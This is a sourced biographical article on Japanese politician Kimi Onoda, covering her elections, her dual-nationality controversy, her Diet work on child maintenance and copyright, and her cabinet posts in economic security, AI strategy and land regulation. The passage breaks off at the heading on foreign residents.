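# Kimi Onoda: career from Tokyo ward assembly to Japan's cabinet

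## How did Onoda get from a games company to the Okayama seat?

Kimi Onoda (born 7 December 1982) is a Japanese politician who represents Okayama Prefecture, in western Japan, in the upper house of parliament. In Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet, she is responsible for economic security, policy on foreign residents and, since September 2026, infectious-disease crises. Economic security means protecting supply chains, key technologies and infrastructure from foreign pressure or leakage. She was also minister for AI strategy from October 2025 to September 2026, when Toshiharu Furukawa took over.

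Japan's parliament, the Diet, has two houses. The lower house has the last word on the budget and the choice of prime minister. Members of the upper house, the House of Councillors, serve six years, and half the seats come up for election every three years. Some members are elected through nationwide party lists and the rest through constituencies that mostly follow prefectural borders. Okayama has two seats but fills only one at each election, so only the top candidate wins. Onoda's party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Until October 2025 its coalition partner was Komeito, a smaller party with loyal supporters. Komeito's recommendation could bring an LDP candidate extra votes.

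### School and first jobs

Onoda has a Japanese mother and an American father. She was born in Chicago (The Standard, *Kimi Onoda becomes rising star in Japans new cabinet*) and moved to Japan at the age of one. Her English profile from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *ONODA Kimi*, at first gave Okayama as her "Place of Birth", probably a loose translation of the Japanese *shusshin*, the place a person comes from. The office later changed the label to "Hometown".

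Onoda grew up in the town of Oku, now part of Setouchi City in Okayama. According to 日本時事新聞's *小野田紀美経済安保相はどんな人か* (2026), a news profile drawn from parliamentary and government records, she attended Seishin Girls' High School and graduated from the political science department of Takushoku University in Tokyo in March 2005. She also earned a licence to teach high school civics.

Onoda says she had wanted to be a politician since elementary school. Many LDP members of the Diet are the children of earlier members, but she had no such connection. In Gakusei Shinbun's *Kimi Onoda, Member of the House of Councillors and Minister of State* (2026), she told student reporters that she came from a single-parent household in the countryside, knew of no realistic way into parliament and concluded that she would have to become famous first. So she modelled and entered beauty pageants. She also worked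 part-time through university to support herself.

Official career lists have no entries for 2005 to 2008. In the interview, Onoda mentioned magazine editing, teaching at a cram school and working for a games company, all before 2011, but she gave no dates. Some of these jobs may belong to the gap and others to her student years. She was recalling them as a sitting minister speaking to teenagers, whom she advised to ignore anyone who calls an ambition impossible, and no independent record confirms the editing or teaching work.

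Onoda's first job with known dates was at Asgard, a company that made CDs and video games, where she worked from 2008 to 2010. 日本時事新聞's summary of her upper-house biography lists publicity, promotion and production among her duties, but does not mention programming or other technical work. Onoda told the student reporters that moving between industries had given her a realistic view of each, which she later found useful in making policy.

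### Four years in Kita Ward

In May 2010 Onoda joined the fifth intake of a political school run by the LDP's Tokyo organisation. Some English accounts call her a "5th year student" there, which looks like a mistranslation because she became a councillor less than a year after enrolling. Training at the school replaced her plan to become a celebrity before entering politics, and the LDP endorsed her in the next local elections.

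Those elections were in Kita Ward (called "Kita City" in some English sources), one of Tokyo's 23 special wards, which have their own mayors and assemblies like cities. Each voter picks one name and, unlike in Okayama, the several dozen candidates with the most votes all win seats, so a newcomer with a party label can get in with a few thousand votes. Onoda won a seat on 24 April 2011, aged 28, and won again on 26 April 2015.

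The official profiles record these two victories but include nothing about what she did in the assembly, such as committee posts, ordinances or campaigns. Her four and a half years as a councillor gave her experience of elected office, but it is unclear whether she built a policy record there. The subjects now associated with her can be traced only from her time in the Diet.

She left the assembly on 3 October 2015, less than six months into her second term, to prepare for the following summer's upper-house election. Candidates for the Diet do not have to live in the constituency where they stand, so a Tokyo councillor could run in Okayama. Onoda was also returning to the prefecture that her upper-house biography describes as her *furusato*, or home.

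### The 2016 election

Satsuki Eda had held the Okayama seat since 1998. He was a former president of the upper house, and his family name was well known in Okayama, where his father, Saburo Eda, had won a seat for the Socialists in 1950. With Satsuki Eda retiring, the Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party, chose Kentaro Kuroishi as its candidate to succeed him. The Japanese Communist Party and the Social Democratic Party also supported Kuroishi. Onoda ran as the LDP's official candidate with Komeito's recommendation.

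Kuroishi's broad backing was part of a national pact. In earlier elections, the LDP had often benefited in single-winner constituencies because several opposition candidates split the vote against it. In 2016, four opposition parties that shared positions on constitutional revision and the government's security laws agreed on one candidate in each of the 32 single-winner constituencies. The joint candidates beat the LDP in 11 of them, according to 芦立 (2017), in *2016年参院選における選挙区の定数増減とアクターの行動の変化*, a study of how changes in the number of seats affected parties and voters that year. It was also the first national election of this kind in which 18- and 19-year-olds could vote.

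Okayama was among the 21 constituencies where the pact failed. On 10 July 2016 Onoda, aged 33, beat Kuroishi by about 108,000 votes in a prefecture with more than 1.5 million registered voters. The LDP had won Okayama's other seat in 2013, so it now held both.

It is hard to say how much of this was Onoda's own doing. She faced a newcomer instead of Eda, and she had Komeito's support as well as her own party's. Her re-election in 2022, by about 180,000 votes and without Komeito, is better evidence of a personal following than her first victory. But the first result shows that she could win without a split opposition, which the LDP could not count on in 2016.

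### Two nationalities

Less than three months after the election, Onoda's citizenship became national news. The controversy over dual nationality had begun with another upper-house member, Renho, whose father was Taiwanese. As the Democratic Party prepared to elect Renho as its leader in September 2016, critics alleged that she still held a second nationality and was therefore unfit for the post. On 3 October, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said in the lower house's budget committee that his basic understanding was that no LDP member of the Diet was a dual national. The next day, news broke that Onoda was still a US citizen.

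The Turning Japanese blog post *Kimi Onoda discovered to have not done the "Choice of Nationality" properly* (2016) reproduced her public explanation and the extract from her family register that she had posted on Facebook. The register is Japan's official record of a family's births, marriages and nationality. To judge her explanation, readers need to know how she came to have two nationalities and what Japanese law required of her.

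Onoda had US nationality at birth, but not Japanese. At the time, a child of married parents normally became Japanese only through a Japanese father. A reform that took effect on 1 January 1985 let mothers pass on nationality too. Under a transitional rule, people under 20 whose mothers were Japanese could obtain Japanese nationality by notifying the justice minister within three years. *重国籍者の国会議員資格* (Okuda and Ryan, 2019), a law-journal article on dual nationals' eligibility for the Diet, describes this rule in connection with Renho, who used it at 17. Onoda became Japanese in the same year, aged two.

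The reform was expected to produce more dual nationals, so it also introduced a duty to choose. Three articles of the Nationality Act matter here:

- Article 14 required anyone who became a dual national before the age of 20 to choose one nationality before turning 22. (Both ages fell by two years in 2022.) A person can choose Japan either by actually giving up the other nationality or by filing a declaration at a municipal office, choosing Japanese nationality and renouncing the foreign one.
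- Article 15 allows the justice minister to send a written demand to someone who has missed the deadline. A person who still makes no choice within a month of the demand loses Japanese nationality.
- Article 16 obliges a person who has filed the declaration to *endeavour* to give up the foreign nationality. It sets no date for doing so. The minister can take Japanese nationality away only if the person then accepts public office in a foreign state in a way that defeats the purpose of the choice.

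The deadline was public. The Consulate-General of Japan in Hagåtña's *国籍離脱届*, a notice for Japanese citizens in Guam, gives the same ages. But the sanctions were not enforced. Okuda and Ryan found that the ministry had never issued an Article 15 demand since the system began, and they knew of no case in which someone had lost Japanese nationality under Article 16. This was partly because whether someone holds a foreign nationality depends on foreign law, and often on facts about the parents that a Japanese municipal office has no good way to check.

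Onoda had until 7 December 2004, her 22nd birthday, to choose a nationality, but she did not do so. She graduated a few months later. In her explanation she wrote that her parents had told her to expect a notice, after she came of age, asking her to choose, but none came. At about 25 she grew uneasy and asked the Foreign Ministry, which replied that she had not lost her Japanese nationality if she had a Japanese passport and a family register. She took this to mean that everything was in order. The ministry's answer, as she reported it, was correct, but she was also still American and had not made the choice that Article 14 required.

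Her story about the notice has some support. Under a 1987 circular, local legal affairs bureaus were to write to people who appeared to have missed the deadline, so it was reasonable for her parents to expect a notice, even though the minister never followed up with formal demands. Her word is the only evidence for the Foreign Ministry's reply.

In 2015, after deciding to run for the Diet, she checked again and learned that she had to file the declaration herself. According to the register extract, she did so on 1 October 2015, two days before she left the ward assembly, and the mayor of Kita Ward accepted it. That fulfilled Article 14, almost eleven years late. Onoda believed that it had also ended her US citizenship, but a declaration to a Japanese mayor has no effect in American law. A US citizen has to renounce before a US official, and the State Department then has to issue a certificate.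 She wrote that she discovered the mistake when the reports about Renho led her to look into her own case again. She apologised for her lack of knowledge and for causing the public anxiety, and said that she had begun the American procedure.

"Turning Japanese" suggests that Onoda had no duty to choose because she was born before 1985. That is doubtful, because the Justice Ministry treated the deadline as binding for Renho, who is fifteen years older and became Japanese under the same reform. On 18 October 2016 the justice minister said, speaking in general terms, that a late declaration fulfils the duty to choose but does not undo the earlier breach. On that view Onoda was in breach from December 2004 to October 2015, which includes all her time in the ward assembly. Okuda and Ryan think there is little point in speaking of a breach when the law attaches no consequence to it until the minister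 sends a demand. On either view, she did not breach Article 14 by still holding American citizenship in 2016, because she had filed her declaration nine months before polling day.

#### Was her election legal?

Onoda was eligible for parliament despite having a second nationality, contrary to a claim still circulating online that she was "illegally elected" and that the constitution barred her. The Public Offices Election Act gives Japanese nationals the right to stand, subject to age limits and to exclusions such as those for certain criminal sentences, and candidates prove their nationality with a copy of the family register. The Act does not exclude Japanese nationals who have a second nationality. Okuda and Ryan reach this conclusion for Diet members in general, and it applies equally to Onoda and Renho.

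The confusion may come from rules for other jobs and other countries. Japan bars dual nationals from its foreign service because host countries are reluctant to grant diplomatic immunity to their own citizens. Australia's constitution disqualifies dual nationals from the federal parliament, and several members lost their seats for this reason from 2017 onwards. The nearest thing to a legal risk in Japan is the offence of giving false information about one's career in an election. Okuda and Ryan argue that this offence does not fit, since a second nationality would not clearly distort voters' judgement, and working out whether one has it can require substantial research into foreign law.

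A bill of 27 September 2016 from the opposition party Nippon Ishin no Kai would have barred dual nationals from standing for election if they had passed the Article 14 deadline without filing a declaration. The bill lapsed. Even if it had been in force that summer, Onoda could have stood, because she had filed her declaration in October 2015.

#### The certificate and the quarrel with Renho

On 2 May 2017 Onoda received the US certificate confirming that she had lost American nationality, and she posted it on Facebook and Twitter. She then became one of Renho's sharpest critics. Renho had said that she filed her own declaration on 7 October 2016, but she had refused to publish her register. In July 2017 Onoda argued that only a register showing the date of the choice could prove that a person was complying with the Nationality Act. She said the issue was legality and that nobody was talking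 about Renho's roots or discrimination. Renho published the register on 18 July and announced her resignation as party leader later that month. In January 2018 Onoda accused Renho of setting people with foreign ancestry against those without it by calling the demand for her register racist.

Onoda had a fair point about the evidence. The register does record the choice of nationality, and she had published hers within a day of the story breaking, while Renho took nine months. But the two cases were closer in law than her criticism implied. Both women had missed the deadline by years, and both had since filed the declaration, Onoda before entering the Diet and Renho after twelve years in it. A register also doesn't prove that someone has only one nationality, since Onoda's was complete while she was still an American citizen.

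Okuda and Ryan go further in Renho's defence. Japan has recognised Beijing, not Taipei, as the government of China since 1972, and under Beijing's nationality law a Chinese citizen settled abroad who voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. They argue that Renho was therefore never a dual national under Japanese law, and that it was up to the Justice Ministry to explain why it had treated her as one. Their argument depends on which government's law applies, and the ministry evidently took a different view. Onoda's American citizenship, by contrast, was not in doubt, and she did not dispute it. In 2021 she brought her own register to the Diet as an example of how a person could break the law unknowingly, and asked the government to identify dual nationals and inform them.

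## What did she do in the upper house before joining the cabinet?

Onoda spent nine years in the upper house before she became a minister. Much of the Diet's work takes place in committees, where members question ministers and officials about bills and policy. The LDP normally settles its position on a government bill before the bill reaches parliament, so questions from its own members seldom change the text. Members can still use their questions to get an assurance into the official minutes, point out a gap or promote an idea that the government has not adopted.

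日本時事新聞 sorted all of Onoda's remarks in the Diet's database of minutes by the role in which she spoke. She made 828 before joining the cabinet: 387 as a committee chair, 360 as an ordinary committee member, 71 as a parliamentary vice-minister and 10 in sittings of the full house. Each turn counts as one remark, even when a chair is only calling the next speaker, so the totals are a poor measure of influence. The 360 remarks as an ordinary member, made in 40 meetings between November 2016 and May 2025, are the best guide to her own interests.

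### Fan works and the Trans-Pacific Partnership

Onoda asked her first questions on 22 November 2016, in the Committee on Education, Culture and Science. The committee was examining changes to copyright law that Japan had to make under the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement between 12 countries that then included the United States.

Many Japanese fans write and draw new stories about existing characters and sell them in self-published books. Nishiguchi (2016) points out in *二次創作と著作権侵害*, an article on fan works and copyright, that the law requires the original author's permission for such adaptations. In practice, many rights holders tolerate them without giving permission. Fans also had some protection because prosecutors could bring a copyright case only if the rights holder complained, a rule Stimson (2015) describes in *Fan Work Unlikely to Be Prosecuted Without Rights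 Holders' Consent*, a report on a ministry hearing about the TPP. The TPP required Japan to drop this rule for some infringements, and fans feared prosecutions that the original artists did not want.

Onoda told the committee that the fan community had been "trembling with anxiety", and asked the government to confirm once more that the change would not cover derivative works. The government had already moved in that direction by April 2016, when Nishiguchi wrote that it appeared to have decided to limit prosecution without a complaint to pirated copies and the like.

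The amended law allows such prosecutions only when someone copies or distributes a commercial work unaltered, for profit or to harm the rights holder, and unfairly damages the holder's expected earnings. A fan's new story normally falls outside this because it is not an unaltered copy. The government had already chosen this limit when Onoda sought a public assurance about it, so she cannot take credit for the limit. Rights holders can still complain about fan works.

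The change took effect only in 2018 (奥邨, 2019, *TPP11協定の発効に伴う改正法の施行について*). The United States had left the TPP in January 2017, so the amendment had to wait for a replacement agreement among the other 11 countries.

### Unpaid child maintenance

Child maintenance was the subject Onoda pursued most persistently. She has said that her mother raised her without receiving any from her father. Between April 2019 and December 2021, she mentioned child maintenance in 18 remarks on five days.

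In Japan, a parent who has a court order for maintenance can ask a court to seize the other parent's wages or savings, but must first identify the employer or bank. A court could already summon debtors to disclose their assets, but few creditors used this procedure. Yoichi Shiraishi, an opposition member of the lower house, cited a figure of about 1,000 cases a year.

In 2019 the government proposed a reform of the Civil Execution Act, the law on enforcing debts and court orders. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act Partially Amending the Civil Execution Act* sets out where the new information would come from:

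- banks and securities firms, for savings and shares
- registry offices, for land and buildings
- municipalities and the pension service, for the debtor's employer.

Only creditors with certain claims, such as child maintenance, can ask for the name of a debtor's employer, according to the Justice Ministry's *養育費の履行確保に向けた取組*, a summary of its work on maintenance. The reform also increased the penalties for debtors who fail to appear or lie about their assets.

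This part of the bill had support beyond the LDP. Shiraishi welcomed the help for parents owed maintenance but objected that the government had bundled it with separate rules on handing over children. Shiraishi also asked the government to take care with debtors' privacy.

When the bill came before the upper house's Legal Affairs Committee on 25 April 2019, Onoda thanked the government for it but said it had gaps. One was that a parent had to go through the disclosure procedure before asking for the employer's name. She also said that 80 per cent of children were not receiving maintenance, which roughly matches a 2016 government survey in which about 24 per cent of single mothers and 3 per cent of single fathers said they were receiving it.

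Onoda also proposed that couples write their My Numbers on the marriage registration form, so that one parent could later trace the other. My Number is the 12-digit identification number that every resident of Japan has. The bill became law on 17 May 2019 without her proposal, and most of it took effect on 1 April 2020.

She returned to the subject in the Budget Committee on 5 March 2020 and the Legal Affairs Committee on 24 March. This time she handed out a flowchart she had made, showing where parents get stuck at each stage of claiming maintenance. She said some gave up on mediation because officials told them it was impossible without the other parent's address. She asked the Justice Ministry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs to let courts look up addresses in the national network of resident registers. She also pointed out that Japan had not joined the Hague convention on recovering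 maintenance across borders.

By October 2020 a Justice Ministry panel on unpaid maintenance was discussing further changes to enforcement and the role of public bodies. In 2024 parliament addressed part of Onoda's complaint in a wider reform of family law. Since April 2026 a parent has been able to make one application covering disclosure of assets, the search for an employer and the seizure of wages. Onoda had criticised the separate steps five years before the law passed, but there is no evidence that her criticism led to the change.

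### Borders and dual nationals

Onoda also questioned the government's response to COVID-19 in the Budget Committee on 5 March 2020. Japan was then refusing entry to foreigners from the Chinese provinces with the worst outbreaks. Officials identified them by where their passports had been issued and by a questionnaire that travellers filled in themselves. Onoda said these checks could not reliably detect people arriving from infected areas. That evening the government asked all arrivals from China and South Korea to isolate for two weeks, though nothing suggests that her question prompted the decision.

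In the same session she praised Taiwan's use of the chip in health insurance cards to ration masks. She argued that a system could prevent shortages and reselling, instead of appeals to emotion or willpower. She wanted more people in Japan to carry the card linked to their My Number. The government was already promoting the card, so she was pressing it to carry out its own policy faster.

On 17 December 2021, again in the Budget Committee, she said the authorities were failing to match airport quarantine data with records from local health centres. As a result, they could not properly trace people who tested positive after passing through the airport.

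In the same session she asked the state to find and inform dual nationals. When the government said it did not know how many there were, Onoda replied that it could not make people obey a law without knowing whom the law affected. She pointed out that her own family register had not shown her American citizenship until she filed her declaration.

The Justice Ministry now offers a checklist, the *重国籍チェックシート*, and encourages people to use it at 18 to find out whether they might have a second nationality. It covers where they were born, what nationality their parents had, and whether they have married a foreigner or been adopted by one. The checklist helps people who know to look for it, but it falls well short of Onoda's request because the state still does not find and contact people who might have a second nationality.

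### Junior posts at Justice and Defence

Onoda joined the LDP's Takeshita faction, formally called Heisei Kenkyukai, in October 2019. Her arrival and that of another upper-house member made it the party's second-largest faction. LDP factions were groups of Diet members that raised money and put their members forward for government and party posts. In September 2020, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga appointed Onoda parliamentary vice-minister of justice. Belonging to a large faction may have helped her, but it is not clear why Suga chose her.

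A parliamentary vice-minister is a Diet member who holds a ministry's third-ranking political post, below the minister and the state minister. Vice-ministers help the minister with particular policies and answer questions in the Diet, but unlike state ministers, they cannot stand in for an absent minister. Their answers give the ministry's position, so they are weak evidence of a vice-minister's own views.

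Onoda held the Justice post until Suga's cabinet resigned in October 2021, and made 31 remarks in that role. The ministry was then working on the problem she had raised as a committee member. In its discussion paper of 14 October 2020, *養育費の取立て・不払いの支援段階に関する制度的課題*, the ministry noted that a parent owed maintenance could already have half of a debtor's wages seized, compared with a quarter for most other debts, and could claim for future instalments before they fell due. It then asked what more the law should do. Onoda had been in office for less than a month by then, and it is unclear what part she played in the work.

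Prime Minister Fumio Kishida appointed Onoda parliamentary vice-minister of defence on 12 August 2022. She held the post until September 2023 and made 40 remarks in the Diet in that role. In December 2022 the government adopted a new national security strategy, which provided for much higher defence spending and for missiles able to strike bases in enemy territory. Onoda had supported both ideas in questionnaires from the broadcaster NHK and the *Mainichi Shimbun* newspaper before that summer's election. Her later defence of the policy was therefore consistent with her stated views, but the strategy was the work of the whole government and cannot be treated as her initiative.

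### Re-election without Komeito

On 15 April 2022, Onoda spoke for both the LDP and Komeito in the full upper house about a bill to tighten economic sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. She said Russia's aggression was escalating and could not be tolerated. Less than three months later, she stood for re-election without Komeito's recommendation.

The two parties had left room for such exceptions. Jiji Press (2022) reported in *自公、参院選「相互推薦」で合意* that their secretaries-general agreed in principle in March 2022 to recommend each other's candidates. The LDP would back Komeito's candidates in five large constituencies. In 38 others, including Okayama, Komeito had no candidate, and the parties' local branches would negotiate and cooperate wherever they reached agreement. The missing recommendation in Okayama broke with the usual pattern but did not end the coalition.

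Onoda won on 10 July 2022 with 54.7 per cent of the vote. Her lead was about 72,000 votes larger than in 2016, and unaffiliated voters helped her. Komeito's supporters could still vote for her, and the national mood and opposing candidates also mattered, so the result does not show that the party's recommendation was worthless.

In the 2022 questionnaires Onoda also backed amending the constitution to mention the Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, and to add emergency powers. When asked whether married couples should be able to keep separate surnames, she did not answer NHK or the *Mainichi* and told Nippon TV she was undecided.

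### Committee chair

After leaving the Defence Ministry, Onoda became a deputy secretary-general of the LDP, a director of the upper house's Cabinet Committee and acting head of the party's group on justice policy. In January 2024 she gave up all three to chair the Committee on Foreign Affairs and Defence.

She explained the move in her June 2024 newsletter, *国政報告レポート*. The appointment came outside the normal time because the previous chair had resigned over the LDP's funding scandal, in which party factions failed to report some of their income from fundraising events, and the party needed a replacement quickly. A chair has to be neutral and cannot ask questions in the committee. Onoda called it "honestly disappointing" to lose her influence just as parliament was taking up several bills she cared about, but added that foreign affairs and defence were clearly important too.

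One of those bills created a system for checking whether people who work with children have convictions for certain sexual offences. Onoda had promised such a system in her 2022 campaign. She welcomed the law as a first step, but thought it covered too few employers and kinds of record. The other bills included the family law reform, which gave new help to parents claiming maintenance, and a bill that made it easier to revoke permanent residence from foreigners who deliberately failed to pay taxes or social insurance. In the newsletter, Onoda wrote that permanent residence was a status the state grants on conditions, not a right. This was the government's bill, but she clearly agreed with it, and policy on foreign residents later became one of her responsibilities as a minister.

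Onoda chaired 28 meetings in 2024. According to the newsletter, her committee had approved five bills and eleven treaties by June. One treaty set up an organisation to manage the fighter aircraft that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. Another allowed Japanese and German forces to share supplies and services. A chair runs the debate and reports the result to the full house, so these approvals are weak evidence of Onoda's own views on defence.

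She later returned to asking questions, and by August 2025 she was chairing the Cabinet Committee, which oversees many of the policies run from the Cabinet Office. She made only eight remarks as its chair, all that August, and joined the cabinet in October. She became chair too late to preside over debate on the AI Promotion Act, Japan's general law on developing and using AI. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025, according to 首相官邸's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*.

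Onoda had little record on AI before her appointment. Her work on technology consisted mainly of the copyright questions and her calls for better use of digital identification and government data. She also served on the LDP's committee for Cool Japan, the policy of promoting Japanese culture abroad, and belonged to a cross-party group of Diet members supporting anime, manga and games. This work gave her some experience with creative industries and administrative technology, but none of it amounts to a position on AI. Her earliest clear statement on AI is in her November 2025 newsletter, published after she became the minister responsible for it.

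## Which cabinet posts did she receive in October 2025, and which does she hold now?

Onoda joined the cabinet on 21 October 2025, when Sanae Takaichi formed her first government. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *TAKAICHI Sanae*, the official page on that cabinet, gives Onoda eight titles in seven fields:

- economic security, under two separate titles
- "a Society of Well-Ordered and Harmonious Coexistence with Foreign Nationals", a new post
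- AI strategy
- science and technology policy
- space policy
- intellectual property strategy
- "Cool Japan" strategy.

She now has four titles in three fields: economic security, again under two titles, coexistence with foreign nationals, and infectious disease crisis management.

### How the posts work

None of these posts put Onoda in charge of a ministry. Six of the original eight titles made her a minister of state for special missions, a cabinet member who handles a named field in the Cabinet Office. That office works directly under the prime minister and coordinates policy across ministries. Such a minister can ask other ministries for documents and explanations, make recommendations and ask what they did in response. She cannot give them orders, but she can ask the prime minister to step in.

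The other two titles, which begin "Minister in charge of", are assignments from the prime minister. For coexistence with foreign nationals, Onoda works through an office in the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's coordinating staff. The justice minister still oversees the Immigration Services Agency, which handles residence permits, so Onoda can influence the rules for foreign residents but does not decide who may stay. Economic security appears twice because she has one title of each kind in that field.

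### Why Takaichi chose her

Minoru Kiuchi held most of the portfolio before her. *KIUCHI Minoru*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, lists economic security, science and technology, space, intellectual property and Cool Japan as his posts under the previous prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. It does not list an AI title, but Kiuchi submitted the AI bill to parliament, according to a profile of him, 日本時事新聞's *城内実日本成長戦略担当相はどんな人か* (2026). He stayed in Takaichi's cabinet as minister for growth strategy and economic policy.

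The post on foreign nationals came from the LDP's coalition talks with the Japan Innovation Party (Nippon Ishin no Kai), its new partner after Komeito left the government. The two parties' agreement of 20 October 2025 called for stronger central direction of policy on foreign residents and a minister to oversee it. Japan Today's *Takaichi creates new cabinet portfolio for 'coexistent society' with foreigners* (2025), a Kyodo news agency report, described Onoda as a relatively young conservative whose patriotic values had won her support on the right.

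That explains why the new post existed and why Onoda suited Takaichi's supporters, but not why Takaichi also gave her AI and science. The most likely reason is that Kiuchi had already combined most of these fields with economic security, and Takaichi largely kept that combination.

### The two later cabinets

In the February 2026 lower house election, the LDP won 316 seats and the Japan Innovation Party won 36. Japan's constitution requires the cabinet to resign after such an election, so Takaichi formed her second cabinet on 18 February. Onoda kept all eight titles, according to the *List of Ministers* from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

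The larger change came with the reshuffle of 17 September 2026. Onoda was one of eight ministers who stayed. She was also one of only two women in the cabinet besides Takaichi (Sim, 2026, *Japan PM projects stability with Cabinet reshuffle but remains 'on thin ice'*). At a press conference that evening, Takaichi said Japan needed further economic security policies, such as establishing "data sovereignty" (national control over data), according to a transcript from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She had therefore reviewed ministers' duties so that Onoda could concentrate on economic security and foreign residents.

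The new digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, took over AI strategy because Takaichi thought digital reform of government could not be separated from AI. He also took over science, space and intellectual property. At least one news report said AI went to Kiuchi, but the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* puts it under Furukawa and shows no AI title for Kiuchi.

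| Field | From 21 October 2025 | Since 17 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic security | Onoda | Onoda |
| Coexistence with foreign nationals | Onoda | Onoda |
| Infectious disease crisis management | Kiuchi | Onoda |
| AI strategy | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Science and technology | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Space | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Intellectual property | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Cool Japan | Onoda | Nobody under that name; Furukawa has a new "content strategy" post |

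Takaichi's explanation is plausible, since Onoda had a major land bill to take through parliament that autumn. The infectious disease post fits that explanation less well, because it gave Onoda a third field just as she was supposed to be concentrating on two, and Takaichi did not mention the post in her opening remarks.

The Cool Japan post has no direct successor. In her interview with Gakusei Shinbun, published in April 2026, Onoda said Cool Japan covered anything about Japan that appeals to people overseas, including food, fashion, traditional culture and nature. The new content post probably covers anime, manga and games, which she talked about most. She said companies and fans had built these industries without government leadership and that politicians should not intervene in them. She thought the state could still protect intellectual property and help with problems companies could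 not solve alone, such as shortages of skilled people. She also wanted a centre where visitors could experience Japanese content, and the government was preparing a plan for public and private investment in the industry. She left the post about five months after the interview appeared, so Furukawa will now decide whether to pursue the centre.

### The economic security law

Onoda gave 483 answers in the Diet as a minister between 7 November 2025 and 30 October 2026, by 日本時事新聞's count. Almost half were in the lower house's Cabinet Committee, which examined her main bill, an amendment to the Economic Security Promotion Act.

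Parliament passed the original Act in 2022. Among other things, it lets the government help companies secure supplies of designated goods, such as semiconductors, and screen important equipment before operators of key infrastructure install it. The Act provided for a review three years after it took effect, and Ishiba's government had promised to do it quickly. Work began in earnest on 7 November 2025, when Takaichi told Onoda to start at once, according to *経済安全保障推進法の 2026年以降改正に向けた動向*, a law firm's briefing on the amendment (松本, 鈴木 and 石川, 2025). Onoda inherited the review and was responsible for turning it into a law.

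She did so in seven months. The Cabinet Secretariat's timeline, *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026), shows that an expert panel reported on 30 January 2026 and the cabinet approved the bill on 19 March. The lower house amended and passed it on 19 May, and the upper house gave final approval on 10 June.

The amendment made four main changes:

- The government can support services that are essential to the supply of critical goods, as well as the goods themselves. Onoda used satellite launches as an example in a speech reported by Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration*.
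- Medical care joins the list of key infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要* (2026), an outline of the changes, explains that this covers certain hospitals and the bodies that run medical data systems. The aim is to stop anyone abroad from using their equipment to disrupt services.
- The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can make "subordinated" investments in projects overseas, such as refuelling bases. A subordinated investor gets its money back after the others, so it takes losses first and makes the project safer for private investors.
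- A government research institute will set up a think tank on economic security, and officials and companies will meet in a new council. Adnkronos' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026), which carried Jiji's report, describes both bodies and the overseas investments.

The main opposition parties voted for the bill. The Communist Party opposed it, arguing in its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (*経済安保法改定が成立*, 2026), that the law would draft companies and research institutes into the government's security strategy, follow the United States in dividing the world economy into blocs, and widen surveillance. The Diet also debated the burden on hospitals, cyberattacks using AI, and how to reconcile the law with economic freedom.

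### Land near bases and border islands

Onoda's other large bill, on land near sensitive sites, was still before parliament in early December 2026. It would strengthen a 2021 law that lets the government investigate how people use land around military bases, coast guard facilities and remote border islands. The existing law requires anyone buying at least 200 square metres in the most sensitive zones to notify the government in advance. Officials can order owners to stop activities that interfere with a facility, such as jamming its radio signals, but they cannot block the purchase.

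A panel set up in March 2026 proposed a permit system, and Onoda promised to submit a bill promptly, according to Japan Today's *Onoda to speed up land purchase law changes after panel proposals*. The bill reached the lower house on 23 October. 日本時事新聞's *重要土地法改正案と実質的支配者法案が衆院通過* (2026), a report on its passage there, sets out how the permits would work:

1. The government designates zones of about 1,000 metres around coast guard facilities and defence sites with precision equipment such as fighters or radar. Uninhabited border islands also qualify.
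2. Anyone who wants to buy land or a building there needs a permit, whatever their nationality and however small the property.
3. The government normally refuses foreign governments, foreign political parties, people working for foreign armed forces, and companies under their control. It also refuses people whom foreign law obliges to cooperate with a military or intelligence service.
4. A sale without a permit is void, and the buyer cannot register the property.

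洪 (2026) reported in *日本修法守護國安設施周邊土地 未經授權交易將面臨3年以下刑期* that both buyer and seller could also face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen. If a foreign government later gains control of a company that owns land, the company would have a year to sell the land before the state sought a forced auction.

The rule about duties under foreign law might exclude ordinary Chinese buyers if read broadly, because China's intelligence law requires citizens to support intelligence work. The rule's scope will depend largely on the criteria the government sets after the bill passes.

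On 10 November Onoda presented the bill to the lower house together with a second one, according to 日本時事新聞's *重要土地法改正案と実質的支配者法案が衆院で審議入り* (2026). The second bill would make most companies report the individuals who ultimately control them, usually people with more than 25 per cent of the votes. Without that information, officials could easily miss that a foreign government controls a Japanese company.

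She based her case for permits on the threat from drones. In committee on 20 November, she argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown the growing danger of attackers launching large numbers of small drones from nearby land, so Japan had to act before a sale. The committee approved the bill that day and asked for clear screening criteria and yearly figures on refusals, according to 洪 (2026), in *防範無人機攻擊 日本眾議院委員會通過法案強化土地監管*. The full lower house passed it on 24 November, with only the Communists against.

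Shimbun Akahata's *土地利用規制法改定案可決* (2026) reports that the Communist objection concerns the constitution's protection of property and freedom of thought. In the upper house's Cabinet Committee on 3 December, the Communist member Sohei Nihi asked whether the government would leave estate agents and others to bear their losses. Shimbun Akahata's *「事前許可」損失放置か* (2026) reports Onoda's answer that, weighed against national security, the burden was a minimum that people should accept. The upper house has until the session ends on 12 December to pass the bill.

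According to government figures for the 2024 financial year, foreign people and companies made 3,498 of the 113,827 acquisitions in the zones under the existing law, or 3.1 per cent. Buyers from China, including Hong Kong, made almost half of the foreign acquisitions. Officials issued no orders or recommendations to stop harmful use that year. These figures suggest that known abuse is rare and that most of the people needing permits would be Japanese. But the absence of orders does not rule out the danger Onoda described, because a buyer planning an attack would have good reason to use the land normally until then.

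### Foreign residents

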